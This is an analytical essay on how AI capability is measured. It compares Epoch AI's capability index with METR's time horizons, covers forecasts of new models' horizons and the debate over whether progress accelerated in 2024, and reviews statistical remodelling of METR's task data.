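Psychologists have long known that tests can agree without measuring the same thing. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and tabulating all the correlations. Two measures of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more with each other than with measures of different traits (discriminant validity). Discriminant validity is unrelated to a benchmark's discrimination, which is the slope of its curve. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* explains that both kinds of validity are needed to claim construct validity, meaning that a measure captures what it is meant to measure.

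Suppose researchers measured software skill and scientific knowledge, each by a time horizon and by benchmark accuracy, and the two software measures had a correlation of 0.85. If the software time horizon had a correlation of only 0.5 with scientific accuracy, the two software measures would seem to share something specific to software. If the software time horizon also had a correlation of 0.85 with scientific accuracy, the agreement between the software measures would not be evidence of anything specific to software, because the horizon would agree just as well with a test of scientific knowledge.

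The test can also show whether measures agree because they share a method. If software accuracy and scientific accuracy correlated at 0.9, but the two measures of software skill correlated at only 0.85, the results would depend more on how researchers measured a skill than on which skill they measured. This could happen if some developers trained their models heavily on benchmark-style questions.

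Epoch AI's correlations provide a rough version of the comparison between traits. Benchmarks in the same category correlate more strongly (0.79) than benchmarks in different categories (0.68), as they should if the categories measure different skills. But the gap is small, so most of the agreement between two mathematics benchmarks would also appear between a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark. The correlations also cover only one family of methods, benchmark scores.

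The results for single benchmarks look worse. A measure of software ability should agree more closely with a coding benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified than with a science benchmark such as GPQA Diamond. But Ho and colleagues found that GPQA Diamond predicted METR's horizons with an R² of 0.75, while SWE-bench Verified had a negative R². Taken at face value, this is a failure of discriminant validity.

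A less damaging possibility is that the two benchmarks covered different sets of models. If the models tested on SWE-bench Verified spanned a shorter period, their horizons would vary less, and even a good predictor would get a low R². A fair comparison would use the same models for both benchmarks and remove the common trend first.

A complete test would need time horizons for several subjects, which METR has begun to collect. METR reports that horizons in other subjects follow similar exponential trends at different levels. Because they all rise, they will probably be highly correlated too, so the comparison would be useful only after removing the trend.

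It can also be hard to tell traits from methods. Marsh and colleagues, in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, list this ambiguity among the problems that have limited modern statistical versions of Campbell and Fiske's approach. With AI, working through a long task without losing track of the goal might be an ability in its own right or a feature of METR's way of testing. Someone who regards it as an ability will expect some disagreement between the index and the horizon, while someone who regards it as a feature of the test will treat that disagreement as an error.

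### Whether the general factor stands for model size

A general factor in benchmark scores may partly reflect model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) examines two ways of extracting capabilities from benchmark results. Social scientists use latent factor models, which explain the correlations among many test scores by a few underlying abilities. They come from research on people, who have no equivalent of a parameter count. Computer scientists use observational scaling laws, which compress benchmark scores into a few components and relate those components to performance on other tasks. Kearns argues that both approaches tend to extract a proxy for model size because scale predicts performance so strongly.

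For example, suppose coding and history scores both rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, and otherwise vary independently by about 3 points. The two scores then have a correlation of about 0.79 among models spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, but zero among models of the same size. An analyst who did not know the sizes would find a strong general factor, although coding and history have nothing in common except that larger models do better at both.

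Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets size influence capabilities and capabilities influence scores, and it allows for measurement error. When Kearns fitted it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the dominant factor that seemed to represent size disappeared. The structured model fitted the data better than the latent factor model by measures that penalize complexity, and it predicted results on held-out benchmarks more accurately than the observational scaling laws did.

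This result does not apply directly to the Epoch index, which includes many closed models and several generations of training methods. The index measures more than size. GPT-4.5 was probably much larger than GPT-4, but it scores below the earlier reasoning model o1. At the frontier, differences in training seem to matter at least as much as size.

The correlation between the Epoch index and METR's time horizon could arise because general ability helps with both, or because larger models and better training improve many separate skills at once. The index is useful for prediction in either case, but the difference matters when a developer improves only some of those skills. If general ability drives both measures, a model trained mainly for mathematics should also get a longer software horizon, whereas if the skills are separate, its index score will rise without its horizon getting longer,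 as may have happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing models of equal size could test this, but most of the developers whose models METR has measured don't disclose model sizes.

### METR's results inside the index

The original comparison was not circular in the way that imputed training compute was, because Ho and colleagues did not use METR's time horizons as one of their 38 benchmarks. However, Epoch AI's current list of 59 input benchmarks includes METR Time Horizons, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the figures come directly from METR's analysis. Repeating the comparison with the current index would therefore partly compare METR's results with themselves.

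The effect is probably small for a model with many scores, but it is larger with fewer scores. Suppose each benchmark counts equally, a model's other scores imply an index of 150, and its time horizon alone implies 158. If the horizon is one of eight scores, the index is 151, and the gap between the index and the horizon shrinks from 8 points to 7. If it is one of four, the minimum that Epoch AI accepts, the index is 152 and the gap shrinks to 6. An analyst can avoid the problem by refitting the index without METR's results.

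### Forecasts made before METR's measurements

A forecast published before METR measures a model is a stricter test than a fit to existing results, because the forecaster cannot adjust the formula to match the answer. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex almost immediately after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, so their release dates gave no reason to expect different time horizons. One forecaster used an extended version of the Epoch index to predict both models' time horizons. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks and fitted the line to eight models from 2025, giving more weight to the more capable ones.

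The forecaster had only three benchmark scores for GPT-5.3 Codex and four for Claude Opus 4.6. The only benchmark the two models shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which GPT-5.3 Codex scored 65% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63%. The formula still gave Claude Opus 4.6 a much longer horizon, largely because of its high score on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of visual puzzles. The forecaster suspected that both companies had published the scores that made their models look good, and lowered the estimates to 8.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex.

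METR published its first measurements on 20 February. According to the blog *AGI Progress Journal*, they were 870 minutes (14.5 hours) for Claude Opus 4.6 and 390 minutes (6.5 hours) for GPT-5.3 Codex. METR later corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates, which lowered the one for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours.

| Model and horizon | Forecast (hours) | METR's measurement (hours) | Forecast ÷ measurement |
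|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 50% | 8.25 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 50% | 8.7 | 14.5, later about 12 | 0.6, later 0.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 80% | 5.5 | 3.1 (early version) | 1.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 50% | 40.3 | at least 16 (early version) | unknown |

The forecaster's Twitter followers guessed without the formula, and their averages were 7.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex. The adjusted forecasts were slightly better for both models and, unlike the followers' guesses, put Claude Opus 4.6 first. But they put the two models nearly level, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 led by a factor of 2.2 in METR's first measurements. The unadjusted formula had given a large gap, so the forecaster's scepticism about the published scores probably made the predicted comparison between the models less accurate.

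A later revision shows how unstable an index based on so few scores can be. When Google published results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the forecaster added them and refitted everything. The new results made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, look harder. Claude Opus 4.6 had a score on ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-5.3 Codex had one on SWE-Bench Pro, so the revised formula reversed their order and put GPT-5.3 Codex slightly ahead, although neither model's own results had changed. METR's measurements contradicted the new order.

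The forecast for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used a version of the index that Anthropic had begun to publish, which follows Epoch AI's method but also draws on Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Barry's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reads the values off Anthropic's plot and fits a line to the logarithm of METR's horizons. (Barry, a statistical consultant, has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, but says the forecast uses only public information.) For the 50% horizon, the line fitted the existing models with an R² above 0.99. The paper predicted a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

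Barry pointed out in advance that METR would probably be unable to test the 50% forecast, because the longest task in its suite took 30 hours and very few took more than 16. METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of the model at 16 hours or more, which is compatible with any forecast of at least 16 hours. The 80% horizon was still within METR's range. METR measured it at 3 hours 6 minutes, so the 80% forecast was 1.8 times too high.

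METR tested an early version of the model that may have been less capable than the one Anthropic scored, so part of this error may not come from the formula. Barry also had to extrapolate beyond the models used to fit the line, and a close fit to those models does not guarantee that the relationship stays linear for more capable ones. The R² above 0.99 was for the 50% horizon, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the 80% forecast should have been.

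A forecast based only on release dates would have come closer. GPT-5, released about eight months before Claude Mythos Preview, had an 80% horizon of 32 minutes on TH1.1. METR's January 2026 update gives doubling times for the 50% horizon of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. If the 80% horizon had grown at these rates, it would have reached between 1.9 and 3.6 hours by Claude Mythos Preview's release, and both figures are nearer to METR's measurement than 5.5 hours is. This comparison was made in hindsight, and a different starting model would change it, but it shows that the index did not clearly improve on the trend in this case.

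The three forecasts that METR could test missed by factors of about 1.3 to 1.8, some too high and some too low. They support the assumption that a general score carries over to software tasks well enough to estimate a new model's time horizon within about a factor of two. They show no large, consistent bias between the two methods, but three forecasts are too few to rule one out.

The misses also don't show which method was at fault, because each is uncertain enough to account for errors of this size. METR's TH1.1 interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of more than four, and adding a third model to the index can reverse the order of two others. An error of a factor of two is also larger than many of the differences people want to measure, so a forecast with this accuracy could easily put two models in the wrong order. On TH1.1, for example, GPT-5's horizon is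 1.8 times that of o3, and Claude Opus 4.5's is 1.5 times that of GPT-5.

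## The acceleration of 2024 in two measures

Epoch AI's capability scores and METR's time horizons both appear to rise faster from 2024 onwards. Because the two measures use different tests, people often treat their agreement as confirmation that AI progress has sped up. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that a single distortion in the tests could have caused the apparent acceleration in both.

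### Finding the break

Ho and colleagues took the models that set a new record on their capability scale at release, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. They fitted the date of the breakpoint as well as the two slopes, and counted the result as an acceleration if the second slope was more than twice the first.

In the historical data, the best breakpoint was in April 2024. The record score rose by 0.352 units per year before then and 0.689 units per year afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. This is just under the procedure's threshold, so it does not count as a detection. Ho and colleagues nevertheless call the break consistent with METR's data, in which the doubling time of the time horizon fell from about seven months to four, a speed-up of about 1.75 times.

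They also tested the procedure on synthetic data, for which they knew the true rate of progress. They generated artificial models and benchmarks, added random noise, and gave each model a random quarter of the benchmarks. When the rate of progress doubled, the procedure usually detected the change within two or three months at moderate noise. But when progress was steady, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period observed. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations, not for confirming them.

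Suppose an acceleration is as likely as not beforehand, and the procedure always detects a real one. After a positive result, the probability of a real acceleration is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.38) ≈ 0.72

With a false-positive rate of 14% it would be 0.88, and with 54% it would be 0.65. These figures allow only for false alarms caused by noise. In the synthetic data, benchmarks become harder at a constant rate, and Ho and colleagues don't describe any change in how sharply the benchmarks discriminate. The 38% therefore doesn't measure how often a change in the benchmarks themselves would look like an acceleration.

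### Different sizes and dates

Epoch AI later added older models to its analysis, so the series ran from December 2021 to December 2025. Only 17 of the 149 models set a record. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible breakpoints and did the same for METR's horizons.

| Analysis | Measure | Break | Change in rate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Capability score | April 2024 | 0.352 to 0.689 units a year | 1.95 |
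| Ho and colleagues, citing METR's data | Time horizon | 2024 | Doubling time from 7 to 4 months | 1.75 |
| Epoch AI, later analysis | Epoch Capabilities Index | April 2024 | 8.3 to 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, later analysis | Time horizon | October 2024 | | 1.4 |

In the later analysis, the two breaks are six months apart and the one in METR's data is much smaller. A 1.4-fold speed-up would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months, not four.

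The uncertainty is large enough to account for the difference in the size of the speed-up. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the speed-up in the index is 1.3 to 3.1. Its interval for the date, March 2023 to August 2024, excludes METR's break in October 2024, but METR's date must have a margin of error too. Two lines fitted the index better than one, even after standard penalties for the extra parameters. When Epoch AI resampled the record-setting models 2,000 times, two lines fitted better in 80 to 90% of the samples, depending on the penalty.

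The individual scores suggest that the break in the index was less dramatic, with progress slowing for about a year after GPT-4 and then returning to its earlier rate. The record rose by about 17 points a year from December 2021, when it was 104.0, to March 2023, when GPT-4 came out and scored 125.8. It rose by only about 1.5 points over the next 13 months, to GPT-4 Turbo's 127.3 in April 2024, then by about 17 points a year again to reach 154.0 by November 2025. The early scores are very uncertain, though. The interval for the first model in the series, DeepMind's Gopher, runs from 82 to 110. Epoch AI also reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions.

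METR's time horizons don't show the same return to an earlier rate. In the data that Epoch AI used, they doubled about every 6.5 months between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4, and about every 4.3 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Both measures show faster progress after 2024 than just before it, but they may differ on whether it was faster than ever.

### The case for corroboration

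Epoch AI says the acceleration in its index is consistent with the one in METR's data, and notes that both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models. An online post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, more explicitly uses the Epoch index as a sanity check on METR's faster trend, which it says could be an artifact of the tasks METR chose, all of which involve coding.

This argument is reasonable if the two measures err independently. Suppose METR's series also had a 38% chance of showing a false acceleration. Both measures would then give false alarms together only 14% of the time, and the probability of a real acceleration would rise from 0.72 to 0.87. If the same distortion caused both false alarms, the second measure would add no evidence.

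The closeness of the dates adds only a little evidence. If each series had one break, equally likely to fall at any time in the same 3.2 years, unrelated breaks would fall within six months of each other about 29% of the time.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes a broader comparison, covering the index, METR's horizons, an index built only from mathematics questions, and another built from results on WeirdML V2. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of trend to the earlier data and compared how well they predicted results over the following six months. The trends ranged from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

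The first three measures accelerated. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fitted them best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact rate. The result held across four ways of preparing the data, including one designed to stop frequent releases from looking like faster progress. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

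Epoch AI also suggests a plausible cause for the acceleration. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, which dominate the three accelerating measures. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

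### Lewis's objection

Lewis starts with the index. When new models score much better on new benchmarks, the models may have improved faster, or scores on those benchmarks may rise more steeply for the same improvement. The fitted slopes can distinguish these possibilities only if all benchmarks share the same S-shaped curve, which Lewis doubts.

Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculated that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older ones. The fit behind the index includes a mild penalty that pulls the benchmarks' slopes towards zero. Without this penalty, the ratio is about 2.

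The new benchmarks also tested the skills that reasoning models are best at, which could make the index rise faster even if the slopes were right. Suppose reasoning ability rises steadily by 12 points a year and other abilities by 6. If reasoning tests make up a third of the index's weight, the index rises by 8 points a year. If later benchmarks increase that share to two thirds, the index rises by 10 points a year, although neither ability has sped up.

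METR's suite has a similar join. Its shortest tasks, roughly a quarter of the total, are single steps of software work, and most of the others are longer tasks from a separate collection called HCAST. Lewis expects the longer tasks to discriminate more sharply because a model must get many steps right in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task about 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time. A gain of 5 points on single steps has become a gain of 25 points. Lewis also finds that progress in METR's overall success rate speeds up at about 25%, close to where the short tasks give way to the longer ones. (METR's fitted curve predicts too much success on short tasks, which Lewis takes as further evidence of different slopes.)

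Both measures, then, begin to rely mainly on sharper tests at about the time reasoning models appear. If the change in tests bends both lines, the two measures agree because they share a distortion, and their agreement is not evidence that AI progress accelerated.

### Steady progress across two joined tests

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose capability rises by exactly 5 units a year. An easy test has tasks that take people 1 to 16 minutes, and a hard test has tasks that take 16 to 256 minutes. Each test covers four doublings, with the tasks spread evenly across them. Models complete the tasks from shortest to longest, so a model's time horizon is the length of the longest task it can complete. Each unit of capability adds 5 percentage points to a model's score on the easy test and 10 on the hard one.

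| Year | True capability | Easy test | Hard test | Time horizon (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 25% | 0% | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 50% | 0% | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 75% | 0% | 8 |
| 4 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 16 |
| 5 | 25 | 100% | 50% | 64 |
| 6 | 30 | 100% | 100% | 256 |

The time horizon doubles every year until year 4 and then every six months, although capability never speeds up. All the horizons in the table are correct, because the models can complete tasks of those lengths. But it would be wrong to infer from the faster doubling that the models had begun to improve faster. Readers can see this from the table's column of true capability, but no such column exists for real models.

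An index that estimated the slopes correctly would avoid it. The yearly gain would be 5 on both the easy test (25/5) and the hard one (50/10). But in this example no model has a middling score on both tests, so we can't determine the hard test's slope from the scores. They fit perfectly with either a slope of 10 and steady progress or a slope of 5 and progress that has doubled in speed.

If the index put the hard test's slope at 7.5, it would show a gain of 50/7.5, or 6.7 units a year, and progress would seem to speed up by a factor of 1.33. This error would arise if Lewis's ratio of 2 were correct and the fit used 1.5 instead. A factor of 1.33 is much smaller than the 1.85 Epoch AI found, so on this rough calculation the penalty on the slopes could explain only part of the acceleration. A shift towards reasoning tests would have to explain the rest.

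### Weighing the two explanations

WeirdML fits Lewis's account well. It is a single benchmark with a fairly low slope, so it has no join between older and newer tests, and it shows no acceleration. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports that a single curve fits the horizons calculated from the benchmark remarkably well from June 2023 to February 2026.

But the result is also compatible with a real acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI notes that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on work under such limits. WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change. Its five-month doubling time is closer to METR's doubling time after 2024 than to METR's earlier one. Progress on WeirdML may therefore have been fast all along, or the series may begin too late to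 include much of the slower period.

The mathematics index is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counts it as a third measure that accelerated. Lewis replies that MATH Level 5, the index's only main benchmark from before 2024, has a slope 30 to 40% lower than the others, and that the bend looks smaller than in the full index, as expected if a smaller change in benchmark slope caused it. But reasoning training helps especially with mathematics, so a real acceleration should appear there too. The mathematics index also isn't independent of the full index, because both use its main benchmarks.

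The choice of tests seems to have mattered in a more recent case. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reports that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch AI's index, but on Anthropic's own version of the index it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and other agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's. This supports Lewis's claim that the mix of benchmarks can determine whether progress seems to speed up, but it doesn't show that the 2024 break was an artifact.

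The timing fits neither explanation well. OpenAI's first reasoning models came out in September 2024, after the end of Epoch AI's interval for the break in the index. The method may have caused this mismatch. Two lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden jump, so fitting them to one may have moved the break earlier. The better fit in the April 2026 analysis allows a jump.

GPT-4 may already have passed the join in METR's suite, which would be a problem for Lewis. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, GPT-3.5 had an average score of 21% and GPT-4 had 36%. If the join is at about 25% in that data, the best model had crossed it by March 2023, more than a year before the break. But the percentages depend on how many long tasks a suite contains, and Lewis may have used a later edition in which GPT-4 was closer to the join.

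Epoch AI also estimated that o1's lead over GPT-4o was worth about ten times more pre-training compute. The estimate comes from three benchmarks that both models took, so joining different tests together cannot explain the lead. This is evidence that capability jumped when reasoning models arrived, at least in science and mathematics. It doesn't show that progress has been faster since, which is the claim that matters most for forecasts.

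Lewis doesn't claim to have proved the objection. A distortion would produce the observed pattern of slopes, but so would other causes, and Lewis acknowledges that inferring the distortion from the pattern would be affirming the consequent. Newer benchmarks might really discriminate more sharply, and the index might correct for this properly. Or older benchmarks might seem to discriminate poorly because most of the models tested are recent and score near the maximum on them.

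Denain, who helped create the index, and Barry, who has worked with both Epoch AI and METR, commented on drafts of the post, though Lewis notes that their help doesn't imply agreement. One commenter wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis, but did not say whether this included the explanation of the 2024 break.

On balance, the evidence favours a real improvement around the time reasoning models arrived, mainly in subjects where answers are easy to check. The size and duration of the change in speed are much less certain. The agreement between the two measures adds little evidence, because both would probably show an acceleration whether Epoch AI or Lewis is right.

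### Tests that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would give the same set of tasks to models from before and after the break. The tasks would have to range from some that GPT-3.5 could complete to some that GPT-5 could not. Using one set would remove the effect of new benchmarks, but the analyst would also need to check that the slope is similar across the whole range. METR already gives every model the same suite, and Lewis's objection still applies because the suite's short and long tasks may have different slopes.

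METR's data allow a partial version of this test, using only the HCAST tasks. Lewis notes that METR's original paper found a steeper trend on these tasks alone. If the join caused the bend, the HCAST trend should be steep throughout, with no break in 2024. If models improved faster, it should bend in 2024 too. But the oldest models complete very few HCAST tasks, so their horizons would be unreliable.

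For the index, one could refit the scores using only benchmarks released before 2024. Lewis did not try this, because removing data could make a real break hard to distinguish from noise. One could account for this by comparing the result with many refits that each leave out the same number of benchmarks at random. If the break usually remained after the random removals but disappeared when the newer benchmarks were removed, that would support Lewis's explanation. Ho and colleagues have already dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, but they reported only the overall rate of progress (a median of 0.54 units a year), not the size of the break.

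The synthetic-data experiment would be easy to extend. Researchers could keep progress steady, make the newer benchmarks 1.5 or 2 times as sharp, and apply the same fitting procedure. Sharper benchmarks alone would be enough to explain the break if the procedure often found speed-ups near 1.9, but not if it rarely found any above 1.3.

Another test would use models released after the break without reasoning training. If sharper tests caused the bend, these models should also seem to improve faster once they reach the same range of scores. For GPT-4.5, one such model, extending the trend from GPT-4 Turbo's score in April 2024 predicts a score at release of 134.6 at the slower rate of 8.3 points a year, or 141.0 at the faster rate of 15.5. GPT-4.5 scores 137.2 in Epoch AI's data, with an interval from 131.4 to 139.3, which includes only the slower prediction. This slightly favours reasoning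 training as the cause, but it is only one model, and an index tilted towards reasoning tests would also lower its score.

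## Two statistical models of METR's task data

METR publishes its results task by task, so other researchers can analyse the same data under different assumptions. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian did this for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used the same tasks, human times and AI attempts as METR, so any difference in results comes from the statistics. They mainly wanted to test METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people.

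### Replacing the straight line

METR's logistic curve relates a system's log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), to a task's human time, t:

log-odds of success = β(c − log₂ t)

Here c is the system's ability and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time t doubles. The log-odds are zero at the 50% time horizon, h, so log₂ h = c. METR gives each system its own β. Nguyen and Fithian compare their models with a simpler version in which all systems share one β, because that version predicts better.

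Their spline model replaces log₂ t with a function f:

log-odds of success = β(c − f(log₂ t))

A spline is a smooth curve made of several polynomial pieces. This one can curve but never decreases, so longer tasks never count as easier on average. All 26 systems share the same f, so it describes how human time converts into difficulty for AI. METR had also tried splines, with a separate one for each system, but they did no better than the straight line.

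Nguyen and Fithian's latent-difficulty model goes further and gives every task its own difficulty, D:

D = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

A family is a group of similar tasks. The two effects allow a task to be harder or easier than is usual for its human time, and allow tasks in the same family to deviate together. For example, if most systems fail a task that takes people ten minutes, the model raises that task's D above the usual value for ten-minute tasks.

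The latent-difficulty model also gives less weight to repeated runs on the same task, because their outcomes tend to be similar. In METR's data, all of a system's runs on a task have the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if every run were independent. Eight runs on one task therefore provide much less evidence than eight independent observations would.

### Tests on held-out tasks

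A more flexible curve can fit existing data better without being more accurate, so Nguyen and Fithian tested predictions on tasks they had left out. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group after fitting each model to the other four. They kept families whole so that no model was tested on near-copies of the tasks used to fit it.

Four measures of error and three ways of weighting the tasks gave 12 comparisons. One measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A prediction of 70% scores 0.09 if the system succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. Another measure tests the 50% time horizon directly by adding a penalty whenever the system fails a task shorter than the horizon or completes a longer one.

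Both new models had a lower average error than the straight-line model in all 12 comparisons. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For six of these systems, the new horizons differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual systems, the improvement in prediction is too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest systems, the straight and bent curves nearly coincide. The analysis therefore gives little reason to revise the latest horizons. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

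### Equal multiples, unequal gains

The fitted f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks in that flat range are about equally hard for AI, although some take people many times longer than others. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

To illustrate the difference, suppose difficulty rises by 1 with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 32 minutes, where it rises by only 0.1 per doubling. The difficulty is then 1.0 at 2 minutes, 1.4 at 32 minutes and 5.4 at 512 minutes. Systems X, Y and Z have horizons of 2, 32 and 512 minutes, each 16 times the last. If β is 0.6, Y completes 56% of 2-minute tasks, compared with X's 50%, while Z completes 92% of 32-minute tasks, compared with Y's 50%.

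The flat stretch may be specific to METR's suite rather than typical of software tasks. It lies fairly close to the point where the suite changes from very short tasks to longer ones from a different collection. Errors in the human completion times could also produce it, and Nguyen and Fithian's analysis takes those times as given.

### A close match from a false assumption

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with the abilities, c, from their latent-difficulty model. Because ability has no natural unit, they shifted and rescaled the scores to fit the logarithm of METR's horizons as closely as possible, which gave an R² of 0.996. METR's horizons were visibly closer to these rescaled scores than to the time horizons from the same model.

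This is surprising because METR's method assumes a straight line, which the latent-difficulty model contradicts. The explanation is that a system's estimated ability depends on its results on every task, and the flat stretch covers only some of them. In a straight-line model with a shared β, fitting chooses each c so that the expected and observed numbers of successes are equal after weighting. Misjudging the difficulty of tasks in one part of the range changes the expected number only slightly.

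The two analyses differ mainly in how they convert ability (c) into minutes (h). One uses a straight line, log₂ h = c, and the other uses a bent curve, f(log₂ h) = c. Where the curve is nearly flat, a small change in c produces a large change in h.

To illustrate this with the invented example, suppose the tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 17 hours. The last row of the table gives the horizons that a straight-line model with a β of 0.45 would infer from the systems' overall success rates.

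| | X | Y | Z | Y's position between X and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True horizon (min) | 2 | 32 | 512 | 50% |
| Ability | 1.0 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 9% |
| Success rate on all tasks | 54% | 58% | 88% | 11% |
| Horizon from straight-line model (min) | 6.5 | 10 | 570 | 10% |

The last column uses a logarithmic scale for the horizons. Y is halfway from X to Z by true horizon, but only about a tenth of the way by ability. The straight-line model also puts Y a tenth of the way. Its output is in minutes, but the spacing between the systems follows their abilities.

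Nguyen and Fithian suggest that something similar may have happened with METR's estimates. They argue that if difficulty is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, the estimates should not be called time horizons, though they may still be valuable measures of ability. Deciding whether to give a system 20-minute tasks requires knowing its horizon, but its ability score may be better for tracking progress between systems. The match also depended on the shape of f, and Nguyen and Fithian note that a stronger bend would have prevented it.

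Two analyses can therefore agree closely on an output even when one rests on a false assumption. By the reasoning of the Perrin calculation, the R² of 0.996 barely supports the straight line, because agreement was likely whether or not the line was right. The rescaling also made the two sets of numbers match in average and spread.

The agreement is even weaker evidence that the data are accurate, because both analyses use the same attempts at the same tasks. If METR had scored a task wrongly, the mistake would affect both. As in the comparison with the Epoch index, the rescaling would also hide an error that multiplied every human time by the same factor.

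### Five questions about validity

Nguyen and Fithian use the term "capability anchoring" for expressing AI ability in terms of an outside quantity, such as human time. They list five questions that determine whether the result has construct validity:

1. Are the tasks representative of the real tasks that people care about?
2. Can one number for a task's difficulty and one for a system's ability describe the results well?
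3. Does human time have the same objective meaning across tasks, and are the measurements accurate?
4. Does human time predict how difficult a task is for AI?
5. Does the same multiple of human time represent the same gain everywhere on the scale?

They assume the answer to the first three questions is yes and test only the last two. In METR's suite, human time predicts difficulty well overall but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, which also means the answer to the fifth question is no. The relationship can be much weaker in other subjects. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. They also see no reason to expect the line to stay straight for tasks longer than those METR now has.

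Adding different tasks can show whether the original ones are representative, which refitting the same data cannot do. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgment. In one, AI systems designed new AI evaluations, and METR's employees considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No statistical model of the older suite could have revealed this weakness, because all of that suite's tasks have answers a computer can check.

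### METR's correction and other modelling choices

METR's estimates can change substantially without new data. In March 2026, METR published a note by Barry on a mistake it had just corrected (METR, 2026). The fitting procedure had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier systems less.

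A shallow slope matters most for strong systems because the suite contains few tasks long enough to show where their success falls to 50%. Suppose a system completes 80% of one-hour tasks. METR's curve then gives

h = 1 hour × 4^(1/β)

where β is the slope with natural logarithms. With a β of 0.55 the horizon is 12.4 hours, and with a β of 0.60 it is 10.1 hours, or 19% less. Comparisons with the Epoch index would not have exposed an error of this size, because forecasts from such indices missed METR's measurements by factors of 1.3 to 1.8.

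Barry also tried 11 other ways of relating success to task length. For Claude Opus 4.6, the results varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. When he tested all the approaches on task families he had left out, the logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian later reproduced this finding.

In one experiment, he changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few failures there make it shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

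The curve can also fit badly in the middle. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, but *How to game the METR plot*, an online post from December 2025, points out that the model succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It failed every task lasting two to four hours.

The table shows how much other reasonable choices change the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon (hours) |
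|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 12.0 |
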